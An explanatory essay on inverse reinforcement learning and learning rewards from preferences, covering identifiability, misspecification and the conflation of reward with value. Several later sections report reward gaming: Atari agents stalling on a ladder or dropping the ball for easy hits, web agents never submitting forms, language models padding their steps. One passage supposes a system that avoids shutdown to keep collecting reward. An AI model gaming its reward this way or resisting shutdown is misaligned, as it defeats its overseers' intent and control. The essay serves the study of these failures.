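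This is a worst case, and producing it can require very strange reward functions. When one of two outcomes becomes a percentage point more likely, redistribution changes the value of an action by 10 only if it moves the two rewards 1,000 further apart. An observer whose prior favours modest rewards would consider that improbable, but this judgement depends on the prior, because behaviour alone cannot exclude such functions. Large rewards are also not always needed, since the cat's behaviour reversed with no reward larger than 4.

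### Watching the agent in several environments

If two reward functions predict different behaviour in a new environment, an observer who can watch the agent there can tell them apart. Amin and Singh studied agents that always act optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state they reach. In their example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also like a square y that lies on the way. An experimenter can move the walls so that the agent has to choose between them. If it goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, it wants both, and the distances show roughly how the two rewards compare.

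Amin and Singh first considered an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state. She pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, where to stay. This halves the number of candidates for the best state in every round, like a knockout tournament, and a second tournament finds the worst. In each of the other states, she then lets the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. She finds the point of indifference for all the states at once by halving each state's range of possible α in every round.

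The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. For a thousand states and an error of 0.01, about 27 are enough: ten for each of the two tournaments and seven for the gambles. The shift and the scale remain ambiguous, but neither affects an optimal agent's behaviour in any environment.

The number is so small because the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state of every environment. She must also be able to make any state last forever and to offer gambles between the best and worst things that could happen to the agent. The agent has to understand each new set of rules and act optimally under it. Nobody could arrange this for a person, though a programmer could arrange much of it for a program in a simulator.

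Amin and Singh therefore also tested a weaker experimenter, who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five squares had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They measured the largest error on any square. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had an average error above 5. After 25 random mazes it was still about 0.97, almost as large as the small rewards. It fell to 0.27 when the experimenter picked each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

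For maximum causal entropy agents, Cao and colleagues showed that two environments are typically enough. These agents choose at random in a way the observer knows, so the observer can infer both the order and the strength of their preferences from how often they make each choice. Behaviour in one environment leaves the value function undetermined. With two environments and the same reward function, the observer has an equation for every state and action, with two unknowns per state, one from each value function. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. The cat's two rooms meet this condition if the observer sees the cat once with γ at 0.5 and once at 0.9. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two agents and for three.

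The result is less reliable in practice when the two environments are nearly alike, because small errors in the estimated policies can then produce large errors in the reward. The proof also assumes that rewards depend only on the state and action, not on the outcome. If rewards can depend on the outcome, changing where actions lead cannot reveal potential shaping, because shaping leaves behaviour the same in all environments with the same discount factor. Only a change in the discount factor can reveal it. An experimenter cannot easily make someone more patient, but she can lower the chance that a game ends after each step, which has the same effect on planning if the player doesn't mind the ending itself.

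A deadline can sometimes make the second environment unnecessary. On the last step, the agent has no future to plan for, so its choices reflect immediate rewards, plus any final reward that the observer already knows. Its earlier choices then show how it values what comes later. Cao and colleagues proved that one agent can be enough in this case, if its rewards do not change over time and its actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. The method fails in a world where the agent must alternate between two groups of states, because adding a constant c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from those in the other, where γ is the discount factor, would not change the agent's behaviour.

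### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

All these results assume that the agent knows how its surroundings work. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead consider an observer who doesn't know the agent's model of the world. The observer can see how much utility each outcome has and knows that the agent, an AI system, maximises it. They represent the agent's model as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each variable from other variables and from hidden factors. Such a model also predicts what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a particular value.

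An agent is *grounded* in an environment if it has correct beliefs about the effects of every decision there. This is plausible for a system trained extensively in that environment, but its beliefs about other environments may be wrong. Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better under every model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

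Their first theorem covers situations in which something forces a variable Z to take the value z. In the simplest case, the agent has no other information about the individual case, and utility Y lies between 0 and 1. The observer can then rule out a decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] > P_d*(z) E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)

The subscripts show which decision the agent took when the observer collected the data. The left side is the lowest value that d could have in the new situation, and the right side is the highest value that d* could have. The observer has evidence about the cases where Z would have been z anyway, because forcing it to z changes nothing there. For all other cases, the formula uses the worst case, a utility of 0 under d and 1 under d*.

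In their medical example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to make as many patients healthy as possible. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart. A clinic wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The table shows two models the system might have. Each pair of numbers gives the results of treatments 0 and 1, where a result of 1 means the patient is healthy.

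| Patient type | Blood pressure level in training | Result in training, both models | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| **Share healthy** | | **40% / 60%** | **20% / 80%** | **80% / 40%** |

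In training, treatment 1 is better and both models predict the same results. With the second drug, a system with model A would keep choosing treatment 1, while one with model B would switch to treatment 0.

The theorem covers all possible models, not only these two. Types 1 and 4 already had blood pressure at level 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 makes both of them healthy, and treatment 0 helps only type 4. In the worst case for treatment 1, it helps nobody else while treatment 0 helps all three remaining types. Treatment 1 then scores 0.4 and treatment 0 scores 0.8, a difference of −0.4, as in model B. In the worst case for treatment 0, it scores 0.2 and treatment 1 scores 1, a difference of −0.8. Since both differences are negative, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Without the data, either difference could have been as low as −1, so the data narrow the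 range a little.

The result depends on how common the new situation was in training. If more than two thirds of the patients had started with blood pressure at level 1, with the same mix of types 1 and 4 among them, the observer could have used the same formula to rule out treatment 0. Observing a system that is grounded in several environments also tightens the bounds. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much earlier behaviour they have seen.

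These bounds allow for every causal model that fits the data, including medically implausible ones. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing something about the causal structure can narrow the bounds. But the observer needs data on the results of every decision, including any that the system rarely takes. Grounding may also be only approximate. When the researchers let the system's beliefs differ slightly from the true probabilities, the bounds in the example fell to −0.55 and −0.88.

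Assuming that the observer can see the utility is also generous, because a system may come to pursue something that was only correlated with it in training. In another version of the example, the system has its own criterion for health, which is met in at least 90% of the cases where the measurement shows a healthy patient. The bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the criterion and the measurement are related, both bounds fall to −1, and the system's behaviour in training does not help predict which treatment it will choose.

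## What happens when the agent's way of planning is unknown

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Nobody knows this about people in any detail. People forget things, look only a few steps ahead and repeat the same mistakes for years, so an observer has to work out both their goals and their mistakes from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its mistakes. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not help.

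Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A behavioural model, such as Boltzmann rationality, is an observer's assumption about the planner. A pair is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume an idealised observer who knows the environment and the person's whole policy, and so can already predict everything the person will do.

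Any reward function is compatible with any policy π under some planner, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. Observing the agent in new environments helped with the optimal agents that Amin and Singh studied, but it does not help here, because a planner can ignore the reward function in every environment.

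### A man who keeps losing at chess

Suppose a man has lost his last hundred games of chess. He thinks hard about his moves, but he keeps taking a pawn left as bait and then losing his queen. Most people would say he wants to win but plays badly. The table lists this explanation and four others that fit his moves equally well.

| What he wants | How he plans | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
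| To win | He looks one move ahead and misses traps | Warn him about the bait |
| Nothing (a reward of zero everywhere) | He makes these moves whatever he wants (the *indifferent* planner) | Anything, since he does not care |
| To make exactly the moves he makes (a reward of 1 for each, 0 for any other) | He picks the action with the highest immediate reward (the *greedy* planner) | Leave him alone, since he has never made a mistake |
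| To make any other moves (−1 for each move he makes, 0 for any other) | He picks the action with the lowest immediate reward (the *anti-greedy* planner) | Stop him whenever he reaches for a piece |
| To lose | He plans as in the top row, but for the opposite of his goal | Help him lose |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle rows degenerate pairs. The bottom row comes from reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner, so the two changes cancel. The man in that row wants to lose, but he mistakenly tries to win and fails to do so.

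His moves do exclude some pairs of goal and planner. If he wanted to lose and planned perfectly, he would have lost in a few moves instead of defending for an hour. But this excludes only that pair, and he could still want to lose if he plans differently.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality gets a definite but bad answer. Suppose that taking the bait is worse by 2 for someone who wants to win and better by 2 for someone who wants to lose, with β at 1. A player then takes the bait 12% of the time if he wants to win and 88% of the time if he wants to lose. Each time the man takes it, the odds that he wants to lose go up by a factor of about 7.4, or 485 million over ten games. Even an observer who initially thought that only one player in a million wants to lose would now be almost certain that this man does. This happens because the Boltzmann model treats mistakes as independent,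 so a player who wants to win is very unlikely to make the same one ten times in a row.

Now suppose that a machine takes over his games. If he wants to win, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and if he wants to lose, the signs are reversed. Guessing wrong costs up to 2 points per game. The machine could play for draws, which costs 1 point either way, but it cannot guarantee anything better. The same holds in general. The *regret* of a policy is how far it falls short of the best one:

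Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R

The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is V*_R − V^π_R, where V*_R is the value of the best policy under R and V^π_R is the value of π. Let D be the difference in value between the best and worst policies under R. A policy with regret r under R has regret D − r under −R, so at least one of these regrets is D/2 or more. A machine that cannot exclude any reward function therefore cannot guarantee regret below half of the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues.

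This is a worst case. Few people want to lose at chess, and a machine that assumes this will usually do much better, but the assumption does not come from the player's moves.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A simplicity prior typically halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so a theory 100 bits longer than another starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely.

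No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the planner p to the reward R gives the policy and takes very little code. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. A program that produces the man's moves needs only a line or two more to specify that he makes them regardless of what he wants, or that he wants to make them. Reversing the signs of both p and R also takes almost no code, so every pair has nearly the same complexity as one with the opposite goal.

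Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the pair most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs. They cite anchoring experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to include the size of this bias for each person and product. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is right, a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pairs.

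Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time does not help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them. For example, the man might want nothing on half of all boards and, on the other half, want exactly the moves he makes.

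The theorems hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is written as "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters, but only if they already knew the reasonable pair. People may have something like this language in their heads, since they can easily see that the man wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this ability to social skills, which seem simple to people but are very hard to program.

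The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable pair contains information about biases that the policy does not, but it can still be the shortest way to produce the policy. Perhaps the most compact description of the man's moves is that he wants to win and looks one move ahead. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they need the same program plus an extra line. The argument might also count against relying on simplicity in physics, which physicists do even though they could put the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and let the laws of nature do nothing. However, a brain may not contain a separate goal and planner, in which case its shortest description need not mention either. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the pair with both signs reversed is at most a few bits longer than the reasonable one, and could be shorter.

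The theorems also cover only what an observer can learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls with a full house. Only one possible hand beats hers, but her opponent has been playing as if he had it. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If she were a program, someone could read the code to see which estimate it uses. This works only if the variable that looks like an estimate of the cards really is one, and the variables in a human brain are not labelled.

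Sometimes even an agent's complete program is not enough to determine its goals. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple agent whose whole algorithm is to keep pressing one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then keep pressing another until the observer presses the switch again. The agent might want to press the first button and lose control of itself whenever the switch is on, or it might want to press whichever button the switch selects.

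### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, about what people value or what counts as rational, that observation alone cannot supply. The forum post *Normative assumptions: regret* treats these assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward function rather than a means of discovering it. This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that behaviour does not determine the reward function. If wanting something is a state of the brain, there may be a fact about what someone wants that their behaviour does not reveal.

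People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. If recalling their social security number changes how much people will pay for an item, almost everyone considers this a bias rather than a value. The theorem applies to human observers as well, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn by observation. A machine could learn to predict these judgements, but it would have to deal with their inconsistency, since people's views of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

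The post on regret describes someone who is given either a sword or an iPhone at random, and who says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. They did not choose the gift, and speaking is just another action, so their behaviour does not show which gift they prefer. An observer who assumes that people express genuine regret will conclude that they prefer the sword. But the same words could also come from someone who wants the sword, wants to lie about it and is bad at lying. If the person also keeps trying to get the sword, a simplicity prior can favour the ordinary explanation, because a planner that fails only at lying is more complicated. Such statements are not always sincere, however, since people also thank relatives for presents they dislike. The post suggests asking people when they are sincere, which assumes that they answer correctly.

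Genuine regret might also leave traces in the brain and body. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a further function that extracts beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. Another idea is that human planning makes good use of limited brainpower in the environments where people evolved, so many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely difficult to work out in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly those evolution selected for.

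**Competence.** A commenter on the forum post *Reward learning summary* proposed assuming that planners tend to be good at getting reward. A planner is then more probable the more reward it would collect, on average, for a randomly chosen goal. This makes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners improbable, along with the man who wants to lose but tries to win. But it favours a perfect planner most, and a perfect planner fits any behaviour if given the right goal. For example, the man's moves are optimal for someone whose only goal is to make those moves.

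The ordinary assumptions are probably enough to infer the chess player's goal. He says he wants to win, he looks upset when he loses, and his friends agree he is bad at chess. It is harder to judge a man who says he wants to give up smoking but smokes every day. His words and his actions suggest different goals, and his friends may disagree about which is the mistake.

### When the model is nearly right

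Most observers know more than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because they have a roughly correct behavioural model and need to know how much its errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. A model that assumes the agent is optimal tolerates none. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about β and still learn how the agent's reward function ranks all policies. The same is true of an observer who assumes a maximum causal entropy agent and is wrong about how random it is.

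If the observer only needs to know which policies are best, it can assume Boltzmann rationality even when the agent's behaviour departs much further from it. The agent's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as in every situation it sometimes takes each action and takes the best actions most often. The chess player can blunder at random without misleading the observer if he plays the best move more often than any other. But if he usually takes the bait, the observer will infer a goal for which taking it is the best move.

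Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, gave a condition for cases in which a small error in the inferred reward function is acceptable. On their scale for the distance between reward functions, 1 means the opposite ranking of policies, and most pairs are about 0.5 apart. Let f be the planner that the observer assumes and g the agent's real one. If f is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, the error is guaranteed to stay within ε exactly when

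g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R

where t changes each reward function by a distance of at most ε. In other words, the agent has to behave exactly as an agent of the assumed kind would if it had a slightly different goal. Villin and colleagues rely on a similar condition. If a nearby reward function explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, the reward function that their method learns transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour does.

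The observer may be unable to tell that its model of the agent's planning is wrong. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability in every state is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward function, so a Boltzmann-rational model can always fit such a policy perfectly in a single environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong behavioural model still yields a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the agent's.

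Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to large errors in the inferred goal. Suppose an agent chooses one of two options 50.1% of the time, but the observer's estimate is 49.9%. The observer will infer the opposite preference, which is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale. If the agent is nearly indifferent, this error hardly matters, and it scores so high because the scale doesn't measure the strength of preferences. But the error is serious if the agent cares a great deal and chooses carelessly (has a low β).

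Skalse and Abate also proved that no error in the assumed discount factor, γ, is small enough to be safe, unless the agent's actions do not affect where it goes. Their example has three states, which could be a trailhead, a summit and a hut. A hiker can walk straight to the hut, for a reward of 0, or go over the summit. The summit route is worth the reward for the climb plus γ times the reward for the descent. The hiker's γ is 0.9, but the observer believes it is 0.95.

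| Reward function | Climb | Descent | Value of summit route, γ = 0.95 | Value of summit route, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hiker's own | −10 | 10 | −0.5 | −1 |
| A mild wrong answer | −10.5 | 10 | −1 | −1.5 |
| An extreme wrong answer | 94 | −100 | −1 | 4 |

For the hiker, the summit route is worth 1 less than the direct path, so with β at 1 she takes it 27% of the time. The observer therefore looks for reward functions that make the summit route worth 1 less than the direct path at a discount factor of 0.95. Both wrong answers do this, but the hiker's own reward function does not, since at that discount factor it would lead her to take the summit route 38% of the time.

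A machine that learned the extreme reward function and planned with the same wrong discount factor would still choose the direct path, because the two errors cancel. But if someone corrected only the discount factor, the machine would take her over the summit. Even if the observer had assumed a more accurate discount factor of 0.901, rewards of 4,504 for the climb and −5,000 for the descent would have had the same effect.

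An observer who excludes such extreme rewards is much safer. If the reward for the descent lies between −10 and 10, every reward function that fits the hiker's behaviour at 0.95 also favours the direct path at 0.9. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid the problem, as long as the true one is among them. Longer plans make this harder, because a reward twenty steps away counts about three times as much at 0.95 as at 0.9. Estimates of how much people discount the future also vary widely.

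**A wrong model of the world.** A mistake about where a single action leads can have the same effect. In the earlier door example, the garden (worth 10) and the street (worth −8) were equally likely, so opening the door was worth 1 on average. If the chance of the garden is really 40%, opening the door is worth −0.8. A person's choice depends on what they *believe* the chance is, as with the person who thought the robot's grid wrapped around.

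These theorems show what can go wrong, but not how often. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) that tested many models of human bias. Wrong models could lead to large errors, but making the models more accurate could reduce those errors. Some researchers try to learn people's biases from data. Others relax the models' assumptions. For example, most models assume that a person's policy stays the same, which is wrong for a chess player who is improving. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes this assumption for people who are still learning a task.

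### Values that do not fit on one scale

All these methods assume that the person has a reward function, even when the assistant is uncertain which one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that the theory and practice of AI alignment are dominated by the idea that preferences, reward or utility can represent human values. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) objects that there may be no such function to find. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so it ranks any two of them. If some values have no common measure, no complete ranking exists.

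Suppose a woman cannot decide between a job abroad and staying near her sick father. If the two options were equally good, a slightly higher salary would lead her to take the job. If she is just as torn after a higher offer, the options are probably hard to compare rather than equally good. An observer who fits a single utility function to her choices might conclude that she doesn't care about money.

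A designer could give the machine several objectives and let it treat some options as incomparable. Spizzirri replies that the machine must still choose one policy when it acts. It can apply hidden weights to the objectives, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, but asking about every decision does not scale. Learning how people want to resolve such conflicts does not solve the problem, because people's values also conflict over how to resolve them. Spizzirri is more sympathetic to updating the values continually, but argues that current methods merely replace one fixed target with a newer one.

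The best reply is that a machine can be useful without a complete ranking of its options. Suppose a website is choosing between three moderation rules. Rule A scores 3 for free expression and 1 for safety, rule B scores 1 and 3, and rule C scores 2 and 0. A beats C on both values, so a machine can reject C without knowing how to weigh them, and needs to ask someone only about A and B. Whether this scales depends on how many decisions are like the one between A and B. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

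This reply requires the machine to distinguish options that are incomparable from options it has too little information about. An assistant that assumes the woman has a single utility function will expect to become more certain as it watches her, and may eventually stop asking. If her values are incommensurable, it cannot learn whether she should take the job, however long it watches her.

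## Telling ends from means

People choose many things partly for their later effects. Someone buying a car thinks about how it will age, and Alice at the lunch counter may be thinking about her afternoon. Christiano and colleagues' standard method of learning from comparisons leaves out these effects because it counts only the reward inside each clip being compared.

Van Roy gives the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid. Most people would prefer a clip of it moving towards the treasure to one of it moving away, even if it reaches the treasure in neither. A program that fits a reward function to such choices in the standard way will treat squares near the treasure as good in themselves.

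Marklund and colleagues call this error *conflation* of reward and value. They rank policies by average reward per step over an endless run. The value V* of a state is then the total reward, over and above that average, that an agent can expect if it starts there and acts as well as possible. A learned reward function r̂ conflates the true reward r with V* if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − κ)r + κV*

for some positive number c and some number k, which only stretch and shift the rewards and so do not affect which policy is best. The *degree of conflation*, κ, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At 1, the program has mistaken value for reward entirely.

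Marklund and colleagues constructed an example in which a slight conflation of means and ends leads to the worst possible result. Such a conflation might seem harmless or even useful, since it encourages the agent to go where people want it to go.

### A boat that never reaches the fish

The example has three states, which could be a harbour, a stretch of rough water and a fishing ground. In the harbour and the rough water, the agent can move or stay. A boat that tries to leave the harbour gets out with probability ε at each step. From the rough water it can always move on to the fishing ground, and from there it returns to the harbour one step later. The owner's rewards are 0 in the harbour, −1 in the rough water and M at the fishing ground.

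Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. Leaving the harbour takes 100 steps on average, so a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 19. Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it assigns the rough water a reward of 1 instead of −1.

| What the boat does | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Goes fishing whenever it can | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Never leaves the harbour | 0 | 0 |
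| Sails into the rough water and stays there | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay in the rough water forever. No policy is worse for the owner, and even keeping the boat in the harbour would be better.

Any learned reward above 0.198 for the rough water has the same effect, because the boat can collect it at every step but can reach the fishing ground only about once in a hundred steps. The rough water's value is 18.6 higher than the harbour's because of the catch that follows, so a degree of conflation of about 6% is enough to trap the boat. If ε were 1/2, a round trip would take only four steps on average, and trapping the boat would require a degree of conflation of about 63%.

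Theorem 1 generalises the example. For any minimum degree of conflation κ, however small, the agent ends up in the rough water if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof shows that M above 9/κ² and ε below κ/3 are sufficient. For 10% conflation, this means a catch worth more than 900 and a chance of leaving the harbour below 1 in 30, though the numbers above show that much less extreme values can be enough. The theorem does not imply that slight conflation is dangerous in every environment.

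Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that together make an environment sensitive to this error:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The agent must also look far enough ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the rough water would be worth 10 in learned reward and going on to the fishing ground would be worth more than 19, so the boat would go fishing. It would stay if the discount factor were 0.99.

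Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that learned its reward function from therapists' choices might treat each short success as an end in itself. A cured patient leaves and provides no further reward, so the AI would get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Similarly, a system whose owner wants it to shut down might get reward for each step towards shutting down and keep running to collect more.

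### How comparisons produce the error

Suppose people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends, but the program models them as judging it by reward alone. The owner of the boat compares pairs of one-step clips that start in the same state. For example, the boat might start in the rough water in both clips, then stay there in one and reach the fishing ground in the other. The reward of the starting state is the same in both clips, so it cancels out, and the owner's choice depends only on the values of the two final states. The program treats this difference in value as a difference in reward.

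According to Theorem 2, if the comparisons link all the states and the program has unlimited data, it learns a reward function equal to the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. The boat would learn rewards of 0 for the harbour, 18.6 for the rough water and 19.8 for the fishing ground. More data of this kind would not help, because the owner's choices do not depend on the reward of the starting state.

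Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. The agent stays in the rough water for any ε between 0 and 1 if

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

When ε is 1/100, the right side is about 1.01. A trip is worth making only if M is above 1, so the boat would get stuck for almost any catch that makes the trip worthwhile.

With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but they acknowledge that real mixtures probably won't fit their definition of conflation exactly. They have no general theorem for other environments.

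### Agents that stalled

The best-known example of stalling comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an old arcade game where the player has to take a ladder to get a key. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took reward models from successful training runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents to maximise them. In three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward rose while the actual score collapsed. Marklund and colleagues point to a video in which the learned reward is high as the agent climbs the ladder, and the agent then stays at the top. In another game, Private Eye, the agent paced back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding.

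This resembles the boat in the rough water, but the cause may be different. In most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, a program compared clips using only the points scored within each one, so its choices could not reflect what would happen later. They suggest that the learned rewards were poorly timed and that agents could exploit this. A reward model that gives reward slightly too early will reward an agent for approaching a goal. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in simulated robots, where the reward model gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually came before high reward. That model had also learned from a program's comparisons. Means and ends can therefore be conflated even when the comparisons don't depend on the future.

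Some evidence also comes from human judges. Ibarz and colleagues told theirs to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but the judges still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created "reward pits", where agents repeated the same useless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the human judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. But rewarding a means can also help. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the real score.

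Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only when they stopped collecting new comparisons. While people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour, they can mark the stalling as bad if they recognise it. Recognising it is easy when an agent is stuck on a ladder, but may be harder when a therapist's patient succeeds at an exercise every week.

More recent systems also stall when developers reward individual steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes web agents that keep filling in form fields and never submit the form. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models to maximize the sum of the scores for each step of a solution, and the models learned to write out preliminary thinking without solving the problem. Those scores measured whether a step was correct, not whether it was useful, so this is not strictly conflation. Cheng and colleagues propose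 scoring a solution by its worst step, so that adding good steps doesn't raise the score.

If the developers know what counts as success, they can reward progress without creating this incentive. An obvious reward for a robot is the increase in its progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). But with a discount factor γ below 1, this amounts to giving the robot an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ for every step it spends in an advanced state. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) notes that the robot may then prefer to stay in such a state rather than risk finishing the task. It uses potential shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to remove the extra reward. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) similarly argues that step rewards for language models should measure how much a step changes the chance of success, rather than how high that chance already is. But a program that has to learn the goal from people's choices has no separate measure of success to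 rely on.

### Learning reward and value together

Marklund and Van Roy propose a model in which people's choices depend on both reward and value. It scores a clip that ends in state s_T by its *bootstrapped return*:

Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

The difference between the two clips' scores then goes into the usual logistic formula, and the program learns r and V together from the same choices. V stands for what the person expects to follow, whether or not they are right. For the person who thought the robot's grid wrapped around, the program can give the left edge a high V without inferring that they want anything there.

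The program can separate the two functions because V counts only once, at the end of a clip, while r counts at every step. Suppose the boat's owner compares two three-step clips, one in which the boat waits an extra step in the harbour and one in which it waits an extra step in the rough water. Both end at the fishing ground, so the value of the final state cancels out. The rewards total −1 in the first clip and −2 in the second, so the owner prefers the first about 73% of the time. If the owner liked rough water and gave it a reward of 1, the totals would be 1 and 2, and the owner would prefer the first clip only 27% of the time. Even the standard method would interpret these choices correctly.

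Marklund and Van Roy proved that their model recovers the person's goals under two main assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between long-run futures. The second is that the person imagines how each clip would continue, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole imagined future. If r and V then fit all of the person's choices between clips, r ranks futures as the person does. The imagined futures can be completely wrong, but the person must expect the effects of each clip to wear off eventually, so the proof does not cover someone who thinks a clip ends in permanent damage.

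Marklund and Van Roy tested the model only on simulated people, so their results don't show whether real people judge clips this way. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Ho and colleagues (2015) in which people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one available. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar idea to model how people judge language models. If people judge clips this way and understand the environment correctly, the bootstrapped model learns a reward function that ranks policies correctly in that environment, but any mistakes in their understanding end up in the learned reward. If people consider only the reward in the clip, the model can set V to zero.

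### Which observations help

In Marklund and Van Roy's simulation on a grid of 25 squares, the program needed about 15,000 choices between pairs of clips to bring the typical error in its estimated rewards down to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. At three to five seconds per choice, a person would need 12 to 21 hours. The program recovered the same goal from two simulated people, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. It learned much more slowly when the differences in value were larger, and faster when both clips ended in the same square.

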